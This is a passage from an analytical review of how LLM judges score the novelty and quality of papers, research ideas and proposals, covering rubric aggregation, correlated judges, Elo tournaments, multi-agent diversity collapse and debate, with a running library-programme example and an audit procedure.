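Peer review tests the same abilities on whole papers, though it covers overall quality and not just novelty. LLM scores are compressed here too, but usually above the middle of the scale. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully machine-written reviews of ICLR 2025 papers gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 out of 10, whatever its quality. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o mentioned about seven items per review as strengths for good papers and slightly more for weak ones, while human reviewers found less to praise in weak papers.

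Some LLM judges rate papers more generously than others. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Most of the models gave higher ratings than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points above the human average. But GPT-5.4 rated the same papers 0.54 points below it.

Some recent models can put papers in roughly the right order. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), the scores from OpenAI's model were too high but correlated at 0.62 with the average human score. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones across 300 submissions. However, none reproduced the gap in human ratings between ordinary accepted papers and the few chosen for a talk. A pipeline that keeps only its top candidate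 depends on this kind of distinction among good candidates.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human papers and machine-written papers on the same topics. In pairs matched by topic, the LLM reviewer scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of cases and the human one in 26%. People who compared the 15 pairs with especially large score gaps preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%. The system that wrote the machine papers had predicted their results instead of running experiments.

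A model then revised the rejected papers to address the reviews and resubmitted them. The reviewer had accepted every machine-written paper by the third round, but it still rejected 5% of the human papers after five revisions. Human reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted one of them. The low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about bias, risk, adversarial attacks and the limitations of existing methods, and human papers with more negative words in their abstracts tended to score lower.

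This suggests that an LLM reviewer can keep rejecting work that some experts value, whatever its authors do to improve it. It doesn't show that novelty was the reason. Nobody measured how novel the papers were, a score of 5 isn't strong praise, and the simulation's reviewer may have been reacting to a negative tone.

### Novelty in a familiar form

These results may mean that LLM judges reward recognisable signs of originality, such as a stated gap in the literature or a link between two fields, as long as the idea stays close to existing work. At the library, an "AI-powered peer-learning hub" might score well for originality even though it is a homework club with a new name, while giving teenagers the keys might score lower because it has none of these signs.

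Two findings support this reading. The Gemini judge's novelty scores fell when the research questions became broader. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against trivial or incremental contributions from the prompt, every judge did worse on pairs that contained a machine-written idea, while performance on pairs of human ideas was mostly unaffected. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that models' research ideas lean heavily toward linking and combining existing work, which can look new without being a real advance.

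Other findings fit less well with a stable preference for familiar forms of novelty. The judge that dismissed a new combination after reading about its two parts was too strict about one such form. A stable preference also shouldn't weaken so much when the prompt mentions reviewers. And broader questions may score lower simply because they are vaguer and give the judge fewer specific claims to credit as new.

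The reading is therefore plausible for some judges' default behaviour, but not as a general rule. A direct test would vary how novel an idea sounds separately from how novel experts consider it, and keep its merit the same. None of these studies did all three. There is better evidence that LLM judges are conservative in a narrower sense, in that they seldom recognise the most original ideas as such and rate ordinary ones as fairly novel. This differs from the familiarity bias in the previous section, because a judge can make both mistakes without preferring predictable wording.

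## How can a rubric reward the standard answer?

A rubric can favour conventional proposals even when the judge scores every criterion correctly, because people usually write the criteria before they see the proposals, with answers they already know to be good in mind. Some judging systems put such an answer in the prompt. The prompt for Prometheus, an open judge model, includes a reference answer that deserves a score of 5 (reproduced in *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024). *CARMO* instead has a language model write new criteria for each question, but that model may also see a reference answer before writing them.

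The judge then scores each criterion separately, and software adds up the scores. If a proposal is good in a way nobody foresaw, no criterion covers that strength, so it earns no credit. A proposal can also lose points on several criteria just because nobody has tried it before.

### A worked example

Suppose the library director gives equal weight to five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The judge scores the gaming evening and the plan to give teenagers the keys on Friday nights as follows.

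| Criterion | Gaming evening | Friday-night keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Evidence | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Novelty | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The keys plan gets full marks for novelty but still loses, because it scores four points more than the gaming evening on novelty and eight fewer across the other four criteria. For the keys plan to win, novelty would need more than a third of the total weight. The gaming evening averages 4.75 on the other four criteria and the keys plan 2.75, so if novelty has weight w and the others share the rest equally, the keys plan wins only when 4w > 2(1 − w). The product rubric in *CreBench* (2025) lists novelty beside effectiveness, aesthetics, manufacturability and systemic complexity, so with equal weights novelty would count for one fifth.

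Some of the eight lost points may come from counting one fact three times. If no other library has tried the plan, it has no published results to cite as evidence, no working example to show that it is feasible, and no safety record. Suppose the judge counted the missing precedent only under evidence, and gave the plan the same marks as the gaming evening for feasibility and safety. Its scores would be 5, 2, 4, 4 and 5, and the two plans would tie at 4.0. That correction is fair only if the low marks for feasibility and safety reflect nothing except missing precedent. Leaving teenagers alone in a public building at night is a real risk, and a judge that takes off points for it isn't biased.

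The rubric also leaves out some of what the plan might achieve. Running the evenings could teach a dozen teenagers to manage a budget, but no criterion covers that. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, call this "construct underrepresentation", a term from educational testing. They also object that adding scores leaves out how criteria affect one another. For example, novelty is worth much less in a plan that can't work. Their case is more an argument than a finding, because their practical evidence is mainly their own failed attempt to break creative judgement into a tree of sub-criteria.

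*QUIET* (Zou and Xu, 2026) offers an alternative, a story-completion test that multiplies its components, as Kim and Runco's formula does. Each answer's score is its success in meeting a stated constraint, times one plus its surprise. We can try this on the library's plans by rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 and treating the average of the four ordinary criteria as success. The gaming evening, the standard plan, gets 0.94 × (1 + 0) = 0.94 and still narrowly beats the keys plan, which gets 0.44 × (1 + 1) = 0.88. A new formula may not be enough if a plan's lack of precedent has already lowered its other scores, which is one reason to report novelty and merit separately.

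### Why people use rubrics

With a rubric, the director can see that the keys plan lost three points for evidence and ask whether that was fair. A single overall mark of 3 would give her no specific judgement to question. A rubric also applies the same stated standards to all twenty proposals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes good criteria as explicit, separable and open to independent checking.

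Rubrics can also protect against plausible nonsense. Gupta and colleagues imagine a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a shallow bulleted list, because the model's training rewarded lists. A criterion for depth of analysis would lower that answer's score. Unusual proposals particularly need such checks, because they often have no track record to judge them by.

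Abandoning the rubric might not help novel proposals either. In Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment, scientists gave each proposal a single score for impact, and they still gave lower scores to the most novel ones.

These benefits depend on the quality of the criteria. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by about 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. In another test it cites, crude model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. The model-written criteria focused on features such as format and length, and tended to miss feasibility and safety. A rubric like that might not mark the keys plan down for safety, but it might favour the proposal with the neatest headings instead.

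### What the CARMO theorem proves

Gupta and colleagues also prove that no fixed list of criteria works for every possible standard of quality. In their set-up, each criterion cᵢ gives a number to every pair of question and answer, and the true reward R is the answer's real quality. A rubric predicts R with a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant. The theorem is that for any finite list of criteria c₁, …, cₙ, there is some reward R that varies between answers and for which

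min E[(R − Σ αᵢcᵢ − β)²] = Var(R)

where the minimum is over all weights αᵢ and constants β. The right-hand side is the error from giving every answer the same average score. For this R, then, even the best weights make the rubric no more accurate than ignoring the answers altogether.

The proof subtracts each criterion's average and treats the result as a vector, so that uncorrelated quantities are at right angles. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. If there are enough different answers, the space of possible rewards has more than n dimensions, so at least one reward is uncorrelated with every criterion.

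Suppose, for example, that a rubric scores plans on how much money and how much freedom they give teenagers, with +1 for a lot and −1 for little on each. Suppose also that plans succeed only when the two match, because money without freedom produces events nobody wanted, while teenagers with freedom but no money are left with an empty room.

| Plan | Money | Freedom | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and a budget | +1 | +1 | +1 |
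| Expensive event run by staff | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Keys without a budget | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Quiet study hour | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Half of the well-funded plans succeed, and so do half of the others. The same is true of plans that score high on freedom, so no weighting of the funding and freedom scores predicts success. Another criterion, whether the two scores match, would predict it perfectly.

The theorem is much weaker than it may sound, because it lets the mathematician choose the reward after seeing the criteria. Nothing suggests that the real merit of proposals resembles a reward built to defeat a rubric. The mathematician could just as easily choose a reward that the rubric predicts perfectly, namely the rubric's own weighted sum. The theorem is also not specifically about novelty, since the reward that a rubric fails to predict could favour conventional answers.

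Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't refute the performance of fixed criteria in practice. The survey goes further and claims that, as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero. The proof doesn't support this, because it assigns no probabilities to rewards. Writing new criteria for each question isn't guaranteed to solve the problem either, because each new list is also finite. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that it does. In their experiments, it improved results on RewardBench, a general test of judges, by 2.1%, but this doesn't show whether it helps unusual answers.

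### Ties among the best answers

A more practical weakness is that a rubric can't separate proposals at the top of its scale. If six of the library's twenty proposals meet every criterion, they all get full marks, even if one is far better than the other five. This differs from middle-score bias because it can happen even when the judge uses the whole scale correctly. It could hurt unusual proposals most, because a plan that has lost points for lack of precedent can't earn extra credit for being exceptional.

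The survey reports that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than they separate good from excellent. In its most striking example, a set of legal tasks called JudgmentBench, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the order of quality, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparison. Legal work may be an extreme case, and a method that ranks legal answers well won't necessarily identify a good unusual plan. Still, a gap that large is a reason not to rely on small differences in rubric scores when only the top proposal is kept.

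### When separate criteria become one

The worked example assumes that the judge scores each criterion separately. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, found that language models may not do this. They used students' solutions to design problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. Experts had already scored these solutions for originality, and the researchers asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate a selection of them. Each person rated overall originality, then three aspects of it: how uncommon the idea was, how remote from everyday ideas, and how clever. About half first saw three example solutions, with scores of 1, 3 and 5.

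These people's ratings of the different aspects correlated at 0.45 to 0.67, so the aspects were related but distinct. Examples barely changed how well their originality ratings matched the earlier expert scores. The correlation was 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them.

The researchers gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Giving the models examples raised their correlations with the expert scores, from 0.60 to 0.74 for Claude and from 0.67 to 0.76 for GPT-4o mini. But it also raised the correlations between originality and its three aspects to as high as 0.99, a level at which the ratings provide almost the same information.

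If this happened across a whole rubric, all five scores would rise and fall together, and almost any set of weights would put the proposals in the same order. Raising novelty's weight above one third therefore wouldn't help the keys plan. The rubric would also mislead anyone auditing it, because five similar scores would look like five independent judgments.

The result may not extend to other criteria, because all three aspects belong to originality and a judge is less likely to merge novelty with, say, safety. Both models are also small and old by current standards. Their originality ratings became more accurate even as the models merged the aspects. The study therefore gives a reason to check how strongly a judge's criteria correlate, but it doesn't show that examples make a judge more conservative.

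### Good scores and repetitive designs

A rubric that scores one answer at a time can't detect that all the answers are alike. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Design Creativity Bench* with screen designs for websites and apps. They wrote 80 pairs of briefs. The two briefs in a pair asked for the same kind of page, such as account settings, but for different products with different content. Fifteen models designed a page for each of the 160 briefs, and a judge checked every page against yes-or-no criteria for its brief.

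The models met between 93.4% and 99.2% of the criteria, and human designers met 98.0%. To measure variety, the researchers scored how much designs differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. They compared designs for the same brief by models from different companies, then compared each model's designs for the two briefs in a pair.

| Comparison | Models | With human designs |
|---|---|---|
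| Same brief, different designers | 0.592 | 0.764 (human and model) |
| Two related briefs | 0.581 | 0.902 (two human designs) |

GPT-6 Astra met 99.1% of the criteria and differed most from other companies' models, but it repeated itself more than any other model, scoring 0.472 on related briefs, where a lower score means more repetition. The five models that met the most criteria repeated themselves more than the five that met the fewest, averaging about 0.53 against 0.61. Three of the top five are GPT models, so this may reflect one company's style. The human designs show that meeting the criteria doesn't require repetition.

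The human figures probably overstate the difference between designers and models. The designers adapted examples from public design libraries, and the two designs in a pair could come from different people, whereas each model is compared with itself. Rusia and colleagues also work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools. More importantly for rubrics, the judge applied the criteria only after the models had finished, so the criteria can't have caused the repetition in this experiment, although the scores didn't reveal it.

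### Rubrics as training rewards

Rubrics could cause repetition if developers use the scores to train the generator. In the library example, the two plans' scores differ by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in the earlier homework club example, a reward gap of that size could turn an even split between the two plans into 88% for the gaming evening. The trained model would then seldom draft the keys plan, whereas using the same scores only to choose between drafts would eliminate the plan after someone had written it.

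The survey describes two further problems that could make this worse. Training can improve answers on the easiest criteria while hiding continued weakness on the harder ones. When a rubric can't distinguish between the best answers, training may optimize for random differences in their scores.

Few studies both train on rubric scores and measure diversity. The closest is *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), in which one model learns to write a primer, a short piece of advice on how to approach a prompt. A second model, which stays unchanged, reads the prompt and the primer and writes the answer. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression of a new era, one primer suggested describing an object that shouldn't exist in that era. The answer described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

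For each prompt, the priming model writes eight primers, and the answering model writes eight answers from each primer. Training then reinforces the primers whose reward is above their group's average. The reward is the product of several scores, so a primer does well only if none of them is low. Some scores measure the quality and variety of the answers, and others measure how much the primers differ from one another. An optional deviation score measures how far the answers are from those the answering model gave before training.

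Another part of the reward comes from an LLM judge that scores the primer against a rubric and is not shown the answers. Albalak and colleagues tried two versions. The criterion-mean judge averages marks out of 100 for qualities such as being specific and offering a way to think about the prompt. The penalty judge starts at 100, takes off 10 points for each of three serious faults and 3 points for each of four minor ones, and gives no credit for strengths.

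They tested the trained systems on 100 open-ended prompts, with 64 answers to each. The last column of the table counts distinct answers, excluding any that were below normal quality or too similar to the original model's answers.

| Deviation rewarded? | Judge | Quality | Distinct answers | Distinct, good and deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Criterion-mean | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| No | Penalty | 88.9 | 34.1 | 10.4 |
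| Yes | Criterion-mean | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |
| Yes | Penalty | 83.6 | 48.4 | 21.5 |

Without a reward for deviation, the penalty judge reduced the number of good, deviating answers by about a third but barely changed average quality. Albalak and colleagues conclude that a rubric that only penalises faults leads the model to write safe, clean primers that do little to vary the answers. When they rewarded deviation directly, the choice of judge made no clear difference.

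However, the two judges also differ in their range of scores. A primer with all seven faults loses only 42 points, so the penalty judge's valid scores run from 58 to 100, while the criterion-mean judge's scores can go as low as 0. The penalty judge may have done worse partly because its scores varied too little to guide training. The confidence intervals reflect differences between prompts but not between repeated training runs, so some of the gap could also be due to chance.

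The better judge in this experiment also averages separate criteria, like the kind of rubric criticised in the worked example. Novelty wasn't one of its five criteria, but it still allowed more variety than the penalty judge. The experiment had no version without a rubric, so it can't show whether either rubric narrowed the answers compared with having none. It does suggest that a developer who wants unusual answers should reward them explicitly, because a list of faults to avoid is unlikely to produce them.

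## Do ranking, voting and group discussion remove unusual proposals?

A system that uses several judges has to combine their scores. Suppose five judges each give the gaming evening 7 out of 10. Two of them give the Friday-night keys plan 10, and the other three give it 4. The gaming evening averages 7.0 and the keys plan 6.4. The gaming evening also wins a majority vote, because three of the five judges prefer it. Either way, the director never learns that two judges gave the keys plan full marks.

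This is often the right result. If the judges are estimating the same quality and differ only by random error, averaging cancels much of that error, and the two 10s were probably overestimates. The three judges who gave low scores may also have noticed a flaw that the other two missed, such as the lack of an adult in the building. A library that can afford only one programme a year may also sensibly prefer a dependable one.

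The result is worse if the disagreement is informative, for example because the two enthusiasts are the only judges who have worked with teenagers. It is also worse when failure does little harm and only the best outcome counts. Suppose the scores match the odds, so that a plan like this one has a 40% chance of being a 10 and a 60% chance of being a 4. If five branches each tried a different plan of this kind, the chance of at least one 10 would be 92%, compared with zero if they all tried plans that reliably score 7.

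Averaging works against proposals that judges disagree about, which aren't always the unusual ones. If three judges had given the keys plan a 10 and two had given it a 4, it would have won under both rules. In the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, scientists disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so averaging doesn't explain why the novel ones did worse.

### Judges that share a bias

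Extra judges help only to the extent that their errors differ. If every judge's score has error variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has error variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This is the same as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges count as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that above two. With a correlation of 0.8, five count as about 1.2.

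Averaging scores doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. If each judge scores an unfamiliar plan two points too low, the average is also two points too low, and the close agreement between judges makes the low score look more trustworthy.

LLM judges could easily share errors because many learned from similar text, but there is little direct evidence. Nguyen and colleagues had three judges from different developers (Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) score answers from six methods of generating text. GPT-5.4 and Claude were much harsher than Qwen. On practical problems, they gave a single model's answers about 31 and 27 out of 100, while Qwen gave 65. But they ranked the six methods in nearly the same order as Qwen, with average rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.91, so a panel of all three would mostly have repeated one judge's ranking.

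Judges may agree because they share a bias or because they are all correct. The test of research questions by Sinhahajari and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a shared bias than agreement alone, because judges from Google and DeepSeek both departed from the experts in the same direction. Averaging those two judges would have kept the error.

### Tournaments

Many systems that generate research ideas rank them through pairwise matches, with ratings borrowed from chess. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) gives the usual Elo formula. After each match, an entrant's rating R becomes

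R + K(S − E), where E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the expected result, and K scales the rating change. If K is 32 and two plans rated 1200 meet, the winner rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. A plan rated 1200 that beats one rated 1400 gains about 24 points, because its expected result was only 0.24.

A match records which proposal won but not by how much. If the keys plan wins 40% of its matches against the gaming evening, its rating will settle about 70 points lower, even if it is far better in the matches it wins and only slightly worse in those it loses. A single rating also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

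*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that ranks hypotheses in this way. Its agents are copies of the Gemini model with different instructions. One agent writes hypotheses, and another discards those that look flawed or already known. The rest enter a tournament with a rating of 1200. The system compares the leading hypotheses through simulated debates and the others through a single judgement.

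Another agent then writes new hypotheses based on the winners, for example by combining or simplifying them, or by making them more feasible. The new hypotheses join the originals in the tournament. Between rounds, the system summarises recurring criticisms and adds the summary to every agent's instructions.

This loop could narrow the search. Hypotheses derived from early winners may fill the pool, and a criticism that recurs in one round affects what the agents write in the next. Other parts of the design counteract this. Novelty is one of the criteria, similar hypotheses are more likely to be compared with each other, and in one step the agents are asked for ideas unlike the existing ones.

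Gottweis and colleagues did not report how novel the hypotheses were before and after ranking, so the tournament's effect on novelty is unknown. Ratings rose steadily during runs on 203 research goals, but the system awarded those ratings itself. Their tests of individual agents include ranking accuracy, the effect of presentation order, and one test of novelty scoring. In that test, the reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search, compared with 2.38 with search. A tournament without search might therefore reward old ideas as new.

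The ranking also depends on what the judge is asked. In the *EvoSci* (2026) tournament, the prompt tells the judge that a top AI conference accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other. The judge is then predicting what reviewers accept, so the ranking will reflect any preference for conventional ideas that it attributes to them. Rewording the prompt can also change pairwise verdicts, which makes ratings less reliable.

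### Groups that write one proposal

Discussion can narrow the range of proposals before any judge sees them. People who brainstorm together tend to produce fewer ideas than the same people working separately, partly because it is hard to think of ideas while listening to others. Crowds also tend to make worse estimates once their members see one another's answers. Chen and colleagues cite this research in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* and test whether groups of language models have similar problems.

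The experiments produced more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In the main experiment, copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic and then produced one proposal. Each type of group held 50 sessions per topic, so the Vendi Scores below show how much the final proposals varied between sessions. The other columns show marks out of 10 from DeepSeek-V3, the same model that wrote the proposals.

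| Personas in the group | Vendi Score | Quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The junior groups' proposals were the most varied and the interdisciplinary experts' proposals were the least varied, while judged quality differed by only 0.62 points. When five doctoral students compared sets of proposals for diversity, their majority view matched the Vendi Score in 87% of cases. Nobody checked the quality ratings against human judgments. The gap in diversity also looks smaller within a single topic, where the averages were 2.76 and 2.20, a difference of 25% instead of 74%.

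The judge gave its highest novelty marks to the least varied groups. A set of proposals can be novel without being varied, so both results could be correct. But the titles suggest that the judge may have rewarded a familiar form of novelty. On neuroscience, the expert groups kept recombining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, while the junior groups' titles ranged from hippocampal replay to alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks.

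Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to authority, and transcripts from the groups with a leader fit this explanation. Collaborators opened with deferential phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of these sessions and opened with disagreement in fewer than 1%. In the published excerpts, the final title recombines topics that the leader assigned at the start.

The diversity scores give weaker support. In the table, groups with a leader were more varied than groups without distinct roles. A separate test of temperature found the opposite: within a topic, groups with a leader scored 2.29 and groups without roles scored 3.09. Another comparison in the same paper implies that the groups without roles scored about 1.66. Because these baseline scores are inconsistent, the experiment can't establish whether a leader reduces variety.

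Seniority alone didn't reduce diversity. When Chen and colleagues varied the personas in a flat discussion with no leader, senior personas scored slightly higher than junior ones (3.02 versus 2.89). The researchers conclude that expertise narrows a group only when combined with hierarchy. However, they don't mention a leader when describing the interdisciplinary groups either. They do say that the experts in those groups collaborate to combine ideas from different fields, and this shared aim may have led every session toward similar proposals.

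They also tested larger groups. The Vendi Score within a topic rose only from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven, so four extra agents added very little variety. Divided by the number of agents, the score fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but nearly all of that drop comes from dividing by a larger number. If the undivided score hadn't changed at all, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.44. There was little reason to expect diversity to grow in proportion to the group, because a group of any size produced only one proposal per session.

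Human groups are often advised to have everyone write down ideas before the discussion. In a further experiment with three agents, this made proposals less varied than a discussion in which every agent saw the whole conversation. With senior personas, the score fell on all 20 topics, from an average of 3.13 to 2.67. With junior personas, it barely changed, from 2.24 to 2.20. Seeing other ideas may help an agent avoid repeating them, though the experiment doesn't test this. Senior groups also produced more varied proposals than junior ones here, so the ranking in the table may not hold for other forms of discussion.

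### Debate

In the debates that Nguyen and colleagues studied, five copies of one model first answer a prompt separately. In each of two rounds, every copy reads the other four answers, criticises them and writes an improved answer. Another copy then picks the best of the five final answers.

Nguyen and colleagues propose two reasons why the answers converge. The first is identity drift. All five copies start with the same instructions and differ only through random sampling, so nothing keeps a copy to its original approach. The second is majority pull. Each copy reads every other answer, so an idea that several copies share has more influence than an idea only one has.

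Following the majority can eliminate a rare proposal even if no one judges its merit. Suppose five copies of a model each independently draft the gaming evening with a probability of 0.6, the homework club with 0.3 and the keys plan with 0.1. If the group adopts its most common draft and breaks ties at random, the gaming evening will win 75% of the time and the keys plan only 3%. If the group instead adopted the draft of one randomly chosen member, the copies would still all agree, but the keys plan would win 10% of the time.

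Agreement within each debate therefore doesn't have to make the results of different debates more alike. This contradicts Proposition 1 in the paper, which states that a fall in diversity within sessions "necessarily induces" a fall across sessions. The proof correctly shows that the Vendi Score of the winners approaches 1 as the winners become identical. But it asserts without proof the earlier step, that more similar answers within each debate lead to more similar winners across debates.

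This step can fail. If five debates each reach unanimous agreement on a different plan, the Vendi Score is 1 within each debate and 5 across the winners. If every debate instead ends with the same five distinct plans, and the judge always picks the gaming evening, the two scores are reversed. The proposition needs a further assumption, for example that separate debates drift toward the same answers. That is plausible when every debater is the same model, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

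Nguyen and colleagues ran each prompt 15 times and calculated the Vendi Score for groups of five winners, so the maximum score is 5. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on two of their four benchmarks. A larger Qwen model marked quality out of 100.

| Method | Science ideas: quality | Science ideas: diversity | Essays: quality | Essays: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.5 | 2.54 | 73.7 | 1.52 |
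| Best of five, no debate | 67.2 | 2.58 | 74.2 | 1.54 |
| Standard debate | 74.0 | 2.47 | 80.6 | 1.47 |
| Debate with expert personas | 72.2 | 2.58 | 82.3 | 1.67 |
| Creative-MAD | 71.5 | 3.04 | 82.8 | 2.24 |

Standard debate raised judged quality considerably and lowered diversity only slightly. Across four models and four benchmarks, diversity was lower than for single answers in all 16 comparisons, by between 1% and 15%, though many of these differences are too small to mean much individually. Longer debates strengthened both effects. On science ideas, going from one round to five raised the quality mark from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowered the diversity score from 2.54 to 2.38. The debate prompt accounts for some of this convergence, because it told each copy of the model to combine the best elements of the other answers.

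In the second row, the one relevant to ranking, a judge picked from five independent answers, and this left diversity almost unchanged. That may be because the five drafts, all from one model, were too similar for the judge's choice to matter much. The test also measured how much the winning answers differed from each other, so it can't show whether the judge passed over the most novel draft.

Creative-MAD, Nguyen and colleagues' modified debate, gives each copy a different way of thinking (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) and repeats that instruction in every round to counter identity drift. It also shows each copy only the two answers least similar to its own, to counter majority pull. Diversity on science ideas rose to 3.04. The score was 2.88 when each copy read two randomly chosen answers instead, so choosing dissimilar ones made some difference.

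On science ideas, standard debate raised quality by 7.5 points and Creative-MAD raised it by 5. In a small blind comparison across 40 prompts, people preferred Creative-MAD's answer 9 times and standard debate's 10 times, and called the rest ties. They found Creative-MAD's set of answers more diverse for 35 of the prompts.

Some of the added variety was useless. For example, when prompted for a way to carry an antique lamp using a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, Creative-MAD produced a reflection on the contradiction between the lamp's size and its value, and never explained how to carry it.

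### Higher novelty scores for groups

Some evidence suggests that groups of agents produce more novel ideas, but language models did most of the scoring. DeepSeek-V3 gave the interdisciplinary groups their high novelty marks, and simulated reviewers assess the ideas in *EvoSci*. In *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025), a language model compares the system's hypotheses with published abstracts. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *AI for Auto-Research* and conclude that even leading models can't judge novelty reliably. They add that machine-generated ideas often weaken once someone implements them.

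Co-Scientist has stronger support because human experts rated its output. Specialists set 11 biomedical problems and scored four systems' answers without knowing which system wrote which. Co-Scientist received the highest novelty rating, 3.64 out of 5. When the specialists ranked the systems by preference, its average rank was 2.36, where random ordering would give 2.5. The other three systems were single models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tournament from the effects of web search, repeated revision or extra computing time.

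In one case, Co-Scientist's tournament ranked a new and correct idea first. Researchers asked the system how certain pieces of bacterial DNA come to appear in many different species. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that the pieces interact with the tails of various viruses, matched what the team had already found but not yet published. One success on a problem the researchers had already solved can't show how often this happens.

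## How can the bias be measured in a given system?

Anyone who runs a system that generates and ranks proposals can measure how novelty changes during ranking, which Co-Scientist's published tests did not measure. It helps to test the judge and the generator separately first, because they need different fixes. If the library's generator drafts only gaming evenings, a fairer judge will still pick a gaming evening.

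### Testing the judge

The following steps test a judge for a bias toward conventional proposals.

1. Ask several people who know the subject to rate a pool of proposals for merit and, separately, for conventionality, without telling them who or what wrote each one.
2. Pair each conventional proposal with an unconventional one of equal merit and similar length. Both should come from people, or both from models.
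3. Show the judge every pair in both orders, and record how often its choice changes.
4. Add pairs with an obvious right answer, such as a sound plan and the same plan with a serious flaw.
5. Repeat the test with the question reworded.
6. Ask other experts to choose between the same pairs, as a human baseline.

The fourth step checks that the judge can do the task at all, because a judge that gave everything the same score would show no style bias but would be useless. The scrambled stories served as this check for Nik Khah and Bahreini. Ji and colleagues measured how far scores moved between a restyled idea and a plain paraphrase of it, so that rewording alone wouldn't count as bias. OpenReviewer is a model trained to review papers, and its scores moved by only 0.08 points when it also saw background papers from the field. But in the same setting it never scored a version with more substance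 above one with less.

Rewriting a plan in a different style can't replace the matched pairs, because making a plan less conventional requires changing its content, which may also change its merit.

The fifth step guards against verdicts that depend on the wording of the question. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a judge whether solutions to practical problems were conventional, then whether they were unconventional. About a fifth of the verdicts contradicted each other.

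### Interpreting 62 out of 100

Suppose the judge picks the conventional proposal in 62 of 100 pairs, where an unbiased judge would average 50. For a share p of n pairs, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The range here is about 52% to 71%, which is evidence of a bias that could be slight or large. The audit would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%.

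The interval also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same few proposals appear in many pairs, one odd proposal can shift the result. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 20 pairs of stories, and GPT-5's stories won 60% of the 140 votes against GPT-4o's. Treating the votes as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%. The study allowed for similarities among votes on the same pair and by the same reader, and its interval was 43% to 78%, which includes an even split.

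Poor matching on merit would make the inference invalid, however many pairs there were. Suppose the conventional proposal is better in 70 of the 100 pairs, and an unbiased judge identifies the better proposal 80% of the time. It will pick the conventional one in 56 of those 70 pairs and, by mistake, in 6 of the other 30. That makes 62, the same count as before, without any bias. If the unconventional proposal were better in 70 pairs, the same judge would pick the conventional one only 38 times, so a judge that picked it 50 times would seem unbiased but would actually favour conventional proposals.

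### Testing the generator

To test a model as a generator, an auditor can draw perhaps fifty answers to each of several prompts and collect the same number from people, one answer per person. The auditor can then measure the variety in each set by computing embedding distances, counting distinct answers, or asking people to sort the answers into groups.

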